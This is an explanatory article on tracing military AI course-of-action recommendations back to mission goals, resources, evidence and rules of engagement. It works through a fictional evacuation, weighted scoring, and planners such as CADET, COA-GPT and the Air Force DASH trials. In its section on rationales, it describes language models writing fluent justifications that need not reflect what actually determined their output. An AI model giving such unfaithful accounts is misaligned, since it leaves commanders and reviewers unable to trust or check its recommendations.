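# Tracing military AI recommendations to mission goals, evidence and rules of engagement

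## Courses of action, rules of engagement and the trace that connects them

Before a military unit acts, its staff works out several ways of doing the job and recommends one to the commander. Some staffs now use AI decision-support systems for part of this work. The software drafts and ranks the options and recommends one, but a person decides. That person needs to be able to check what the recommendation depends on. The commander, or anyone who later reviews the commander's choice, can do this by following a set of links, called the trace, from the recommended option back to the mission goals it serves, the people and vehicles it uses, the evidence it is based on, and the rules of engagement that permit or forbid it.

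The idea of linking comes from computing, but almost everything at the ends of the links comes from older military and legal practice.

### From a mission to an approved option

A mission is the task that a higher headquarters gives a unit and the reason for it. The commander's intent is a short statement of an operation's purpose and desired end state. It leaves out the method so that subordinates can adapt when the situation changes and still aim at the same result. A course of action is one complete option for carrying out the mission, which the staff compares with others before the commander chooses. The Marine Corps Association's *The Marine Corps Planning Process* lists several tests for these options, including that they must differ from one another and that each must address all the tasks. These two tests protect the commander's choice. For example, two convoys on the same road an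 hour apart are hardly different options, and a plan that gets patients to the roadside but not to the hospital will understate the resources the mission needs.

The US Army calls its version of this work the military decision-making process. The Army's definition, which The Lightning Press' *Military Decision Making Process (MDMP)* reproduces, describes an iterative method for understanding a mission, developing a course of action and producing a plan or order. It has seven steps:

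1. Receipt of mission. The order arrives from above, and the staff works out how much time it has.
2. Mission analysis. The staff breaks the order into tasks and limits, and sorts what it knows from what it is assuming.
3. Course-of-action development. The staff drafts the options.
4. Course-of-action analysis. The staff plays each option through against what the enemy, the weather or bad luck might do, usually in a wargame.
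5. Course-of-action comparison. The staff sets the options side by side against the commander's criteria.
6. Course-of-action approval. The commander picks one, changes one or sends the staff back.
7. Orders production, dissemination and transition. The chosen option becomes an order, and the planners hand it to the people who will run it.

Kuczynski (2023), in *Military Decision-Making Process*, warns staffs against treating these steps as a checklist, and reports that staffs which train in the process beforehand do better in the Army's large exercises. Staff members already do something like tracing. According to a handbook from the Center for Army Lessons Learned, each of them follows the information in one field, such as supply or intelligence, works out how it affects the options and applies it to any recommendation. The handbook also notes that early errors do more damage as planning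 goes on. With human planners, though, the connection between a piece of information and a recommendation is mostly kept in somebody's head or notebook.

Staffs also depart from the sequence in practice. Harrell (2026), in *Staff Processes in LSCO Part III*, collects what Army observers saw when division headquarters, which command upwards of ten thousand soldiers, rehearsed large-scale combat. In a division, one cell of the staff controls the current fight while another refines the plan for the next one and a plans cell works on whatever comes after that. A fully manned plans cell needs about two days to run the whole process. The observers found that staffs tended to squeeze the development and analysis of options into one meeting, or to go straight from development to targeting. Harrell objects that the analysis needs finished options. Software that generates and ranks options in a single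 run makes the shortcut even easier, because a ranking looks like an analysis whether or not anyone has played the options through.

Harrell also notes that the cell refining the next fight has to turn assumptions into facts or "non-facts" as reports come in, so a trace has to keep each assumption visible until someone settles it. He says the handover between cells often amounts to files dropped in a shared folder. He wants a face-to-face briefing over a map, which he thinks can take fifteen minutes, so that nothing gets lost. A trace could carry the reasons for a plan across that handover, but only if someone opens it. It would also need updating, because the Army's planning manual, which Harrell quotes, describes any plan as an interim product based on what the staff understood at one moment.

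### What rules of engagement are

The *Sanremo Handbook on Rules of Engagement* (Cole, Drew and colleagues, 2009) describes rules of engagement as the means by which competent authorities set the circumstances and limits within which a force may pursue its objectives. The rules authorise or limit the use of force, the positioning of units and the use of particular capabilities. They appear in standing directives, deployment orders and operation plans. Some nations treat them as guidance and others as lawful commands. Carswell (2014), a former military lawyer writing as a delegate of the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), calls them orders in *Converting treaties into tactics on military operations*. A prohibition rules out an option for a staff under binding rules, but where the rules are guidance it is closer to a warning, and somebody will have to answer for disregarding it.

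National authorities approve the rules of engagement, or the governing body of an organisation such as the United Nations does so with its members' agreement. Operations or plans officers usually draft them with a legal adviser. In the United States, the standing rules come from an instruction that the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff issued in June 2005, and the *Operational Law Handbook 2020* (2020), a manual for military lawyers, still listed that version as current. Rules for individual missions change faster. Cole and colleagues provide message formats for requesting, authorising and implementing a rule, and they expect commanders to review the rules continuously as the threat and the politics change. Anyone checking a recommendation against the rules therefore has to know which version was in force at the time.

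Governments generally classify rules of engagement at the same level as the operation order, so most people never see a real set. The published examples, such as the Sanremo handbook and the *Newport Rules of Engagement Handbook*, are models for training and drafting. A trace that quotes a live rule would presumably need the same protection as the rule.

Rules of engagement are distinct from the law of armed conflict, which binds a force whatever its commander prefers. The ICRC's *Handbook on International Rules Governing Military Operations* (2013) derives that law largely from more than thirty treaties and from custom. Carswell describes the law as the outer boundary of permissible conduct, with national policy usually keeping the rules well inside it. The rules may be stricter than the law but never looser. For example, the law accepts some incidental harm to civilians in an attack if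 the harm is not excessive in relation to the expected military advantage, but a commander may forbid any attack that will foreseeably cause such harm. A rule that permits an action is therefore good evidence that the action is lawful, but it does not replace the legal judgement.

Rules of engagement also differ from operation orders. Cole and colleagues stress that they do not assign missions or tasks or give tactical instructions. For example, an operation order sends a convoy to a hospital, and the rules of engagement limit what its escort may do on the way.

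### How the rules are written and read

Cole and colleagues draft their model rules as prohibitions, restrictions and permissions, with blanks for mission details such as range, weapon type or nationality. In the Lieber Institute's *Rules of Engagement in Large-Scale Combat Operations* (2024), Chris De Cock, formerly the senior legal adviser at the EU's military-strategic headquarters, gives the typical form of a numbered rule: the use of minimum force, excluding deadly force, for a stated purpose is authorised.

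Three conventions matter for software that applies rules of engagement. First, under the Sanremo approach, if the rules do not address a measure, commanders must assume that they have no authority for it beyond self-defence (ordinary freedoms of navigation and overflight are an exception). A program should therefore not report an action as clear merely because it finds no prohibition. Second, a unit may use retained rules only after a named higher commander has given specific approval, either case by case or for a set period, area or mission. Third, a commander may tighten the rules for subordinates but cannot loosen them, so the rules in force for a company can be narrower than those the government approved.

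Applying many of these terms requires judgement. A hostile act is an attack, and hostile intent is the threat of an imminent one. Cole and colleagues ask for evidence of both capability and intention before inferring hostile intent. They list conduct that may indicate it, including aiming weapons, closing to within weapon range, illuminating a unit with radar and ignoring warnings, but insist that no checklist can settle the matter. Carswell calls rules that depend on such behaviour conduct-based. Status-based rules, which apply only in armed conflict, allow force against members of a declared hostile force whatever they are doing at the time.

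The distinction can decide whether the stated reason for a shooting is the right one. De Cock cites a case that the lawyer Charles Garraway discussed. On 24 March 2003, at a checkpoint south of Basra, soldiers shot dead an Iraqi who had been throwing rocks, and accidentally killed their own commander as well. The authorities brought no charges, and the British Attorney General later explained that, on the soldiers' evidence, they had fired to defend the commander. Garraway thought this was the wrong test because, in an international armed conflict, the question was whether the Iraqi was a legitimate target. The shooting had two possible grounds, each with its own conditions, and a record that contained only the word "permitted" would not show which one the soldiers relied on.

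"Proportionality" has a similar problem. In self-defence it means force that matches the threat, while in the law of attack it means weighing expected civilian harm against expected military advantage. De Cock objects that planners apply the first meaning in armed conflict, where he thinks it hinders commanders without any legal need. He argues that even self-defence against an enemy in wartime falls under the law of attack. NATO's targeting doctrine, as he reads it, leaves such cases to national law. A system that retrieves rules by their wording will return rules that use either meaning, and lawyers have not agreed on where one stops applying and the other starts.

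### Recommending an action and selecting a target

Once a person has activated it, an autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without further human action, whereas a decision-support system only produces an output. Someone must still give the order to act, and that person is responsible for it. *Ethical Considerations for the Military Use of Artificial Intelligence in Visual Reconnaissance* (Anneken, Burkart et al., 2025), a white paper from the German sensor maker HENSOLDT and the research institute Fraunhofer IOSB, states that the human must remain the "final and sole decision-maker".

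One of their own scenarios shows how narrow the gap can become. A reconnaissance operator watches a town through a chat-style assistant. When an enemy armoured vehicle stops near a school, the operator asks whether it is now an eligible target, and the assistant replies that it is not, because of the school. Meanwhile, a second assistant reports that a hostile convoy has passed certain coordinates and become a valid target. The operator verifies this and approves the target. This is still decision support, but the value of the approval depends on what the verification involves. If the operator lacks the means or the time to check the claim, the approval is a formality shaped by automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion without enough checking. Planning an evacuation is much further removed from the use of force than approving a target, but it has the same weakness, since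 an approved plan can put armed soldiers on a particular road.

### A fictional evacuation

Suppose that thirty wounded people must reach a hospital within 6 hours, with little disruption to a nearby town. Nobody has carried out this evacuation, and the place does not exist. A decision-support system offers the staff three courses of action:

- Option A is an escorted convoy on the north road.
- Option B is a convoy through the town, past a school.
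- Option C is a helicopter lift.

The staff's evidence on the north road is a drone image that is 40 minutes old and a patrol report that is 9 hours old. Nine hours is longer than the time allowed for the evacuation.

Two of the mission's rules of engagement affect the choice. Rule 2 is a conduct-based rule that governs what the escort may do if it meets trouble, allowing force only against a hostile act or demonstrated hostile intent. Rule 4 bars armed escorts within 500 metres of a school without approval from brigade, a higher headquarters. It works like a retained rule, since one named authority can lift the bar. Option B would need that approval if its convoy took an armed escort past the school.

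The system scores the options against the mission's goals and recommends Option A. A commander who sees only that recommendation has no way to judge it.

### The trace as a graph

In mathematics, a graph is a set of points, called nodes, with links between them. The trace of a recommendation is a graph with seven types of node: recommendation, action, goal, resource, evidence item, assumption and rule. It has five types of link: serves, uses, rests on, permitted by and forbidden by.

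Formally, a trace is a pair (*N*, *L*), where *N* is the set of nodes, each with one type, and *L* is a set of triples (*x*, *k*, *y*). In each triple, *x* and *y* are nodes and *k* is one of the five kinds of link. For example, (drive the north road, rests on, drone image) is one link. Its direction matters because the drone image does not rest on the decision to drive.

A recommendation consists of actions, such as loading the wounded, driving the road and escorting the vehicles. Each action is defined as part of a recommendation, so the two need no separate link. Most links start from an action because different parts of a plan can depend on different things.

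| Link | From | To | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| serves | action | goal | Driving the north road serves the goal of reaching the hospital within 6 hours |
| uses | action | resource | Escorting the convoy uses the escort vehicles and their crews |
| rests on | recommendation or action | evidence item or assumption | Driving the north road rests on the drone image, and on the assumption that nothing has changed in the 40 minutes since |
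| permitted by | action | rule | Returning fire at an attacker is permitted by Rule 2 |
| forbidden by | action | rule | Taking an armed escort past the school is forbidden by Rule 4, unless brigade approves |

The assumption in the third row needs its own node because no evidence supports it. If a new image shows the road unchanged, the staff can replace the assumption with an evidence item. If the image shows a crater, the assumption is false and everything that depends on it is in question.

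The fifth row belongs to Option B, which the system did not recommend. The trace needs links for rejected options too, because if it covered only Option A, the commander could not see that a rule blocks Option B or that one call to brigade might remove that obstacle.

Because each link is a separate entry, a reader can follow the graph in either direction. The legal adviser can start from the recommendation, find each action that might involve force and look for a rule that permits it. Under the convention on silence, an action that needs authority but has no "permitted by" link is unauthorised until someone shows otherwise. In the other direction, if the patrol leader admits to having reported on the wrong road, a search for every triple that ends in the patrol report returns the actions that rest on it, and so the options that contain them. The search shows which parts of the plan have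 lost some support, but not whether the system would now recommend another option. To find that out, someone has to remove the report and run the system again, which is called a removal test.

Each link is also a claim that can be wrong. A planner or program may have attached a "serves" link to an action that contributes nothing to the goal. Drawing the graph makes each claim specific enough to dispute.

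### Logs, rationales and views inside a model

Three other things often pass for a trace.

A log is a chronological record of what a system and its users did. Anneken and colleagues describe a submarine officer who is warned that the software cannot classify a vessel and clicks a button to look closer, which the software logs. The entry is useful because a reviewer can later establish that the officer saw the warning and when, but it does not record why the vessel was hard to classify. Similarly, a log of the evacuation might show when the system loaded the patrol report but not whether the report influenced the ranking.

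A rationale is the set of reasons that a system states for its output. Language models, which are AI systems trained to produce text, write rationales fluently. A model asked to justify Option A could write a sensible paragraph about the drone image even if the ranking came only from a table of travel times. A rationale can be a faithful explanation, meaning that it names what actually determined the output. If it isn't faithful, dividing it into nodes and links makes it tidier but doesn't correct it.

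Techniques that examine a model's inner workings come closer to the computation, but they usually cover one component. Grad-CAM, a common technique for image classifiers, uses signals from inside a neural network to mark the areas of a picture that favoured a given label. Other techniques produce the same sort of map from outside, by varying the input and watching the output. Anneken and colleagues used one of these on a photograph of a whaling ship, to which their classifier had given 28% confidence as a training ship and 20% as a military patrol boat. The map showed that the harpoon on the bow had raised the military score, and a person who recognises a harpoon can quickly resolve the doubt. Such a map helps people interpret one piece of evidence, but it doesn't show which goal an action serves or whether a rule allows it, so in a trace it would be attached to a single evidence node.

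The same white paper defines traceability, drawing partly on the US Department of Defense's principles for military AI. Under this definition, a user must be able to understand both a result and the process that led to it. Where a system has several layers, such as a neural network feeding a set of hand-written rules, each layer and their combination must be explained, which the paper acknowledges is highly challenging. The definition also covers designers' and developers' understanding of the system, and accountability through monitoring, auditing and logging.

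The trace is narrower than the white paper's definition, since it concerns one recommendation at a time and leaves out how well the developers understood their own software. It also requires goals and resources, which the definition does not mention. The white paper covers rules of engagement separately, under proportionality, where it requires a system's results to agree with humanitarian law, a legitimate military objective and the rules in force. Its three scenarios are illustrations with mock-up screens, written so that the recommendations agree with the rules of engagement. With a working system, somebody would have to check that agreement, and would need to see which rule the system had applied to which action.

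### Five readers

People come to a trace with different questions, and the differences affect what it must contain.

| Reader | Question | Links to follow first |
|---|---|---|
| Commander | Does Option A achieve my intent, and what would make B or C the better choice? | serves, uses |
| Legal adviser | Which rule permits each possible use of force, and whose approval do we still need? | permitted by, forbidden by |
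| Intelligence analyst | What do we know about the north road, how old is it, and what are we assuming? | rests on |
| Tester | Do these links match what the system computed? | all five, compared with repeated runs |
| Investigator | What did the commander have in front of them when they decided, and what did the system hold that they never saw? | all five, as they stood at that moment |

The commander, the legal adviser and the analyst read the trace before the decision and have little time. The commander may have a few minutes and will not want forty nodes on a screen. The legal adviser has to judge whether the facts meet the terms of a rule, so the trace should give the rule's text and any conditions attached to it as well as its number. The analyst may have information that the system lacks, for instance that the patrol filed its report at night, and needs a place to add it.

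The tester works mostly before deployment and tries to catch the system linking a recommendation to evidence that played no part in it. The investigator comes last, perhaps months later, after a convoy has come under fire or a patient has died on the way. By then newer reports have replaced the drone image and someone may have amended Rule 4. A trace that always shows the latest information would suit the commander but mislead the investigator, who needs to see the trace as it stood when the image was 40 minutes old.

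## Linking a recommended action to mission goals and resources

The "serves" links show what a convoy on the north road would achieve, and the "uses" links show what the unit needs to run it. The goals come from an order, often from a sentence or two of prose, and the resources come from lists of vehicles, crews, fuel and hours.

### From a written intent to a tree of goals

A goal tree starts from the commander's desired end state, divides it into smaller goals, and divides those into tasks that units can carry out and measures that show whether they succeeded. Suppose the intent for the evacuation reads, "Get all thirty wounded to the hospital within 6 hours and disturb the town as little as possible." That sentence states two goals, speed and low disruption. Any staff officer would add a third, that nobody should come to further harm on the way, but the trace should mark this goal as an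 inference and name the person who made it.

Planners distinguish specified tasks, which the higher headquarters assigns outright, from implied tasks, which the staff works out for itself. *Architecture of an AI-Based Automated Course of Action Generation System* (Park, Shim and Kim, 2026) proposes a South Korean planning system in which a language model reads the order and extracts both kinds of task, along with the purpose, the constraints and the end state. In the paper's example, the specified task is to secure an objective area, the purpose is to let the forces behind move through, and the implied task is to secure the route to the area. Orders suit this treatment because they follow a fixed five-part layout. Park and colleagues warn that errors at this stage make flawed options much more likely, and they ask for more precision here than anywhere else in the system. A trace should therefore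 link each specified goal to the sentence it came from. An implied goal has no such sentence, so the trace should name a person responsible for it.

Software helps less with goals that nobody has stated. Wilcox and Metcalf (2026), in *AI Command and Staff*, describe an exercise in July 2025 at which Army strategists drafted American policy after a Chinese cyber-attack. The scenario text didn't mention Taiwan, the students left it out of their proposals, and the language model they were using never raised it. The human facilitator brought it up. One classroom episode proves little about language models in general, but a goal tree built from the same inputs would also have omitted Taiwan, and every link in it could still have been correct.

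The lowest level of the tree holds the measures. US counterinsurgency doctrine distinguishes a measure of performance, which shows a commander whether the force did the task, from a measure of effectiveness, which shows whether the situation moved towards the goal. In the evacuation, the number of ambulances loaded in the first half hour is a measure of performance, and the number of patients in the hospital's care after 6 hours is a measure of effectiveness.

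*Course of Action Ontology for Counterinsurgency Operations* (Darr, Benjamin and Mayer, 2010) builds both kinds of measure into an ontology, a formal vocabulary of things and relations that software can search. A course of action consists of phases, and each phase contains activities and ends in an outcome described by measures of effectiveness. An activity applies only in certain states and leads to a new state, so a planner can reason backwards from a goal. To restore essential services, the force must first establish civil control, and before that it must establish security. Reading the same chain forwards gives the "serves" links for a checkpoint, which helps control movement, which helps establish security, and so on up to the commander's objective.

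The weak point in that chain is the step from completing a task to achieving its purpose. Darr and colleagues left the influence of performance on effectiveness to future research, so in their ontology an expert asserts that checkpoints and a census will bring more normal traffic back to a district. They also describe how such an assertion can go wrong. A commander who wants people to feel closer to their local government builds roads and distributes aid through local officials, but this has no effect because people do not trust the officials. A new commander arrives, finds no record of this, and tries the same thing. A stored "serves" link marked as failed would have helped the second commander more than a list of the roads.

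### Attaching actions to the tree and to the inventory

Once the goals are set, each action in an option needs a link to at least one goal it serves and a list of the resources it uses. For Option A, suppose an ambulance carries four patients and the drive to the hospital takes 100 minutes. Thirty patients then need eight ambulances.

| Action in Option A | Serves | Uses |
|---|---|---|
| Load the wounded | Reaching the hospital within 6 hours | Eight ambulances and crews for 30 minutes |
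| Drive the north road | Reaching the hospital within 6 hours; little disruption to the town | The same eight ambulances and crews for 100 minutes, and their fuel |
| Escort the convoy | No further harm on the way | Two escort vehicles and crews for 100 minutes, and their fuel |

A program can run two checks on such a table. The first finds actions linked to no goal, which are either pointless or missing their reason. The second finds goals linked to no action, which the option does not address. This second check automates the Marine planners' test that an option must address every task. Neither check shows that the links in the table are correct.

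The "uses" column needs more than a bare link. Loading and driving both use eight ambulances, but they are the same eight, so the unit needs eight and not sixteen. Each "uses" link therefore has to carry a quantity and a time window. Feasibility then has an exact meaning. For every resource *r* and every moment *t*,

Σ *q*(*a*, *r*, *t*) ≤ *S*(*r*, *t*)

where *q*(*a*, *r*, *t*) is the amount of the resource that action *a* occupies at that moment, the sum runs over all the actions in the option, and *S*(*r*, *t*) is the amount available to this mission. Vehicles and crews become free again when an action ends. Fuel does not, so for fuel the sum has to include everything the convoy has burned up to *t*.

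### What different planners leave behind

Whether software can fill in these links depends on how it plans. Some planners use rules to break tasks down, some search or learn by trial and error, and some write the plan as text.

The Course of Action Development and Evaluation Tool, or CADET, is an early example of planning by rule. Its developers began work in 1996 with US Army money, and the Pentagon's research agency DARPA later used it too. *Decision Aids for Adversarial Planning in Military Operations* (2016) says CADET turned a high-level option into a detailed battle plan and wargamed that plan to test its feasibility. The program picked a task, added the subtasks its knowledge base listed for that type of task, and then applied rules to predict the enemy's reaction and the friendly answer to it. *Coalition-based Planning of Military Operations* (Ground, Kott and Budd, 2016) stresses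 that CADET interleaved planning with scheduling, routing, and estimates of losses and consumption. If a fight was going to empty a company's fuel tanks, for example, the program added a refuelling task, and later tasks had to fit around it.

A planner of this kind produces most of a goal tree as a by-product. Someone who asks why a fuel truck should be at a crossroads at four in the morning can follow the record up to the refuelling task, then to the tank company, then to the attack. The tree stops at the attack because staff officers supplied the main activities. CADET worked out how to carry out an attack but did not assess whether it served the commander's purpose. Its main output was a synchronisation matrix, a grid that shows which unit does what, where and when, but omits the parent tasks unless someone exports them separately.

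The developers tested CADET by asking nine serving officers to grade plans from five exercise scenarios. Some plans came from a staff and others from CADET with light editing by a retired officer, and the judges were not told which were which. The grades were statistically indistinguishable, although the staffs had spent about 16 person-hours on each plan and the planner using CADET about 0.4. The judges did not grade the reasons for the plans, so the result does not show whether a commander would have found CADET's decompositions a satisfactory explanation.

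Planners that use search or reinforcement learning produce scores. A search planner tries many combinations of actions, scores each one and keeps the best. In reinforcement learning, a program plays a simulation repeatedly and learns to favour actions that earn more points. *COA-GPT* (Goecks and Waytowich, 2024) compares its own planner with several programs trained this way, one of which needed 112,000 simulated battles to train. All of them played a scenario built on the strategy game StarCraft II, with pieces altered to behave like tanks, infantry and aircraft. The mission was to cross a river, destroy the enemy and seize an objective on the far side.

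In that scenario, a side gained 10 points for each unit that crossed a bridge and each enemy unit destroyed, and lost 10 for each retreat over a bridge and each friendly unit lost. Goecks and Waytowich list no points for taking the objective, which was the purpose of the operation. Under this scoring, losing one friendly unit and destroying one enemy unit also cancel out, a trade-off the written mission doesn't state. A score links an action to the points it is expected to earn, but someone still has to link those points to the mission goals.

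COA-GPT, a planner that Goecks and Waytowich built at the US Army Research Laboratory, writes its plans as text. It gives a general-purpose language model, GPT-4 Turbo, the mission, the terrain, the position of every unit and some extracts from doctrine, and asks for a plan in a fixed format. Each plan has a name, an overview and one command for each friendly unit, such as moving to a coordinate or attacking a particular enemy unit. The plan therefore contains the "uses" links, at least for units, but not the "serves" links, because the format has no field for the purpose of an individual command. All the reasoning goes into the overview, where the prompt instructs the model to explain why the plan is feasible, acceptable, suitable and different from the others. A staff normally applies these tests to a plan, but here the model itself writes that its plan passes them.

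The template in the prompt happens to illustrate the risk. Its entry for an aviation unit contains a command with an infantry unit's identification number. A commander reading the overview probably wouldn't notice the mismatch, though a few lines of code would detect it.

In the game, the plans outscored the trained programs on average without any human help, and after two rounds of feedback the best version came within 3.4% of a human expert's mean score. The plans also lost more friendly units than the other methods did. Goecks and Waytowich suspect this is because each unit followed a single command from start to finish, while the human and the trained programs could keep adjusting. The enemy mostly sat in fixed defensive positions, so the test was fairly easy. In one feedback round, a person typed an instruction that both aviation units should attack the enemy's aviation, and the next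 version of the plan changed accordingly. If the system stores that instruction beside the commands that changed, a reviewer has good evidence of why those commands are there.

COA-GPT is still experimental. The U.S. Army's *Army data researchers reshape Soldier-AI collaboration to strengthen, accelerate battlefield planning* (2026) places it at Project Convergence Capstone 6, a large exercise in California in July 2026. Amar Marathe, who manages the programme, said that communicating intent clearly to machines, across a team of soldiers and systems, is a major scientific hurdle. His team now lets leaders draw on a shared map as well as type. A drawn arrow may show a route better than a sentence, but it is no better at explaining why the route matters.

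*AI-Driven Course of Action Generation Using Neuro-symbolic Methods* (Harradon, Golan and colleagues, 2024) combines reinforcement learning with a small programming language whose terms stand for meaningful actions and observations. The neural network learns to pick among these terms instead of among raw moves. The researchers tested the method on a version of StarCraft II with sea and undersea operations and support functions added. People can interpret the resulting sequence of actions, but the network still chooses each action because it earned reward.

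Park and colleagues propose an architecture in which language models read orders, other models work out the terrain and the enemy's position, and a simulation tests the options against the enemy's most likely plan. The system would then compare the options on probability of success, expected damage and reliability. Park and colleagues want it to justify each predicted outcome to the commander and show in which phase of the operation an option gained or lost its advantage, and they call explainable AI essential throughout. These requirements are sensible, but a working system would have to carry each task extracted from the orders through the simulation so that the final ranking could be traced back to that task.

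| Planner | What it can link to goals | What it can link to resources | What someone has to add |
|---|---|---|---|
| CADET | Each subtask, to its parent task | Units, times, routes, fuel, losses | Why the main activities serve the intent |
| Course-of-action ontology | Activities, to outcomes and objectives | Measures of effort, such as patrol hours | Evidence that the activity produces the outcome |
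| Reinforcement learning | Actions, to expected points | Commands for each unit | What the points stand for |
| COA-GPT | The whole plan, in one overview | One command for each unit | A purpose for each command and a separate check of feasibility |
| Harradon and colleagues' generator | Readable actions, to reward | Units and support functions in the simulation | The connection from reward to intent |
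| Park and colleagues' architecture | Tasks and end state, to the text of the order | Friendly assets, as input to the options | A working system, and links that survive the simulation |

### Scoring options against several goals

The evacuation has three goals, and no option is best at all of them. To rank the options, a system has to turn three judgements into one number. The common method, which Darr and colleagues also use, is a weighted sum:

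*u*(*o*) = Σ *w*ₖ · *a*ₖ(*o*)

Here *a*ₖ(*o*) is the score of option *o* on criterion *k*, and *w*ₖ is the weight of that criterion. The weights add up to 1. Suppose that the system scores each option from 0 to 10 on time, safety and civilian disruption, where a high score for disruption means that the town notices little. The weights are 0.5 for time, 0.3 for safety and 0.2 for disruption. Option A then gets

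0.5 × 7 + 0.3 × 8.2 + 0.2 × 8 = 3.5 + 2.46 + 1.6 = 7.56

or 7.6 after rounding. The 8.2 for safety depends on what the staff knows about the north road and has a derivation of its own. The table gives the totals for all three options, and then the totals under two other sets of weights.

| Option | Time | Safety | Disruption | Weights 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 | Weights 0.7, 0.2, 0.1 | Weights 0.2, 0.2, 0.6 |
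|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, north road | 7 | 8.2 | 8 | **7.6** | 7.3 | 7.8 |
| B, through the town | 9 | 6 | 3 | 6.9 | **7.8** | 4.8 |
| C, helicopter | 6 | 6 | 10 | 6.8 | 6.4 | **8.4** |

Each option wins under one set of weights. The roads, vehicles and patients are the same in both columns, and only the weights differ. If the commander cares more about time, the system recommends the convoy past the school, and if disruption matters more, it recommends evacuating the wounded by air. Because the weights decide the result, a trace has to show them along with the scores, and it has to show who set them. A weight might come from the commander, from a staff officer filling in a form, or from a default the software company chose for another customer, but it expresses the commander's intent only if the commander set it.

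Darr and colleagues' ontology can rank the same outcomes from the point of view of different groups, such as the force itself or an Afghan tribal community. An expert usually plays the part of the group and states its preferences. The last column of the table could be an officer's guess at the priorities of the town's residents. It would be useful to show a commander, provided the trace recorded that an officer had guessed it.

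It is also possible to ask how firm a ranking is. Subtracting B's total from A's gives

−2*w*(time) + 2.2*w*(safety) + 5*w*(disruption)

and A leads as long as this is positive. If the weights slide evenly from the first set to the second, the lead passes to B when time reaches about 0.62. Two commanders who put time at 0.6 and 0.65 would therefore get different recommendations, and few people could say with confidence which of those numbers they meant.

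Darr and colleagues make the same point in general terms, that it is unrealistic to expect anyone to state such trade-offs precisely. They were developing a method from 1980s decision theory that asks for comparisons instead. Suppose the commander says only that time matters at least as much as safety, and safety at least as much as disruption. The difference between A and C is *w*(time) + 2.2*w*(safety) − 2*w*(disruption), which is positive for any weights in that order, so A beats C. The order doesn't settle the choice between A and B, but the staff can now ask the commander specifically how much disruption in the town a faster journey is worth.

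The scores need as much scrutiny as the weights. In the ontology, a program converts raw information into a number and then converts that number into a value between 0 and 1. One example function returns 0 for anything up to 5, 0.5 between 5 and 7, and 1 from 7 upwards, so 5.1 and 6.9 get the same score but 7.0 scores 0.5 higher. The ontology stipulates numbers for verbal ratings, with 500 for "high", 100 for "medium" and 50 for "low". The default rule sets missing figures to 0. Where less is better, as with travel time, a missing figure would then look like a perfect result unless a later step caught it. A trace should keep the raw figure, the conversion and a flag for anything missing.

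A weighted sum also lets strength on one criterion make up for failure on another, which is wrong for a hard limit such as the 6-hour deadline. A convoy that arrives after 7 hours has missed the deadline, however quiet the town was. The system should check hard limits, including those on resources, before it scores any options, and the trace should list each option that failed and the limit it broke.

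### The Air Force's DASH experiments

The largest public trials of software that generates military options are the US Air Force's Decision Advantage Sprints for Human-Machine Teaming, or DASH. In three sprints in Las Vegas in 2025, software teams worked alongside serving battle managers, the people who direct aircraft and other forces during a fight, and wrote tools for one part of the job. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Air Force DASH sprint pioneers human-machine teaming for faster battle management decisions* reports that four industry teams and one Air Force coding team took part in DASH-1 with American and Canadian battle managers. The Air Force claimed a seven-fold gain in speed with no more mistakes than people made.

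DASH-2 tested AI tools for matching weapons to identified targets. Henley, in *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy*, reports that seven teams, six from industry, watched crews work without machine help, built and revised their tools, and then compared crews working alone with crews using the software. The tools produced recommendations in under ten seconds, and two companies' tools each generated more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour. Collins (2026), in *How the US Air Force Is Building AI Into Battle Management*, adds that the systems ranked each recommendation according to the situation and the commander's intent.

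Estimates of the speed gain differ. Collins gives 16-fold. In Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025), Maj. Gen. Robert Claude said that the tools made ten plans in about eight seconds while the staff made three in about 16 minutes, which works out to 400 times as many plans per second. He also said that not all of the machine's plans were viable. In The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*, he gave the example of a weapon with an infrared sensor chosen for a target under cloud. That choice can be linked to the goal of hitting the target and to a weapon in the inventory, but neither link records the weather condition that makes the weapon unsuitable.

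Henley rates the software as accurate as the crews overall, but one tool's recommendations were valid only 70% of the time. A single change to its algorithm would have raised that above 90%. Errors add up when there are so many solutions to check. Six thousand solutions to 20 problems is 300 per problem, and if 30% of them don't work, about 90 per problem are invalid. Claude described the mistakes as subtle, so finding them takes expert time that the tool's speed was supposed to save.

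In DASH-3, in September 2025, AI tools and human planners produced whole courses of action across air, sea, space and other domains. DVIDS's *Human-Machine Teaming in Battle Management*, an official account on the US military's media service, reports that the tools took under a minute and the human planners around 19 minutes. The best tool's options were viable and tactically valid 97% of the time, compared with 48% for the human planners. Col. John Ohlund, who led the work, said his team had observed no hallucinations, meaning confident but false output from a model.

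Ohlund himself gave most of the reasons for caution in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment*. The organisers had deliberately taken the participants out of their usual work and put them under time pressure. One was an enlisted airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. The human and machine planners all received about 20 pages of documents beforehand, including the commander's intent and spreadsheets of weapon performance, and the people forgot parts of them. The company whose tool reached 97% had cleaned up every spreadsheet and converted the narrative documents into a form its software could use. The 97% is also the best tool's result, so it is little guide to how the others performed. Ohlund considered none of the tools ready for operational use.

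The 97% also doesn't show that the software had learned to avoid the infrared mistake from DASH-2, which was a failure to account for weather. The DASH-3 simulation could not fully represent weather, so the organisers entered it by hand as closed airfields and delays.

Still, a staff that gets about half its options wrong under pressure is a poor standard for software, and the result counts against the view that people will catch whatever the machine misses. It also shows the value of good preparation, since the winning tool worked from a clean table of what each weapon can do, which is what a "uses" link needs to point to. The published accounts focus on speed and validity and give little detail on the reasons the tools attached to their plans. The Air Force has continued the series. *USAF Sees Faster Decision-Making Speed in MASH ABMS Experiment* (Host, 2026) covers a larger event in May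 2026 at which Ohlund again saw faster decisions, with the data analysis unfinished, and *DAF Advances AI, C2 Modernization in Latest DASH Experiment* (Edwards, 2026) describes a further DASH experiment in September.

### Calculation, geography and the impossible plan

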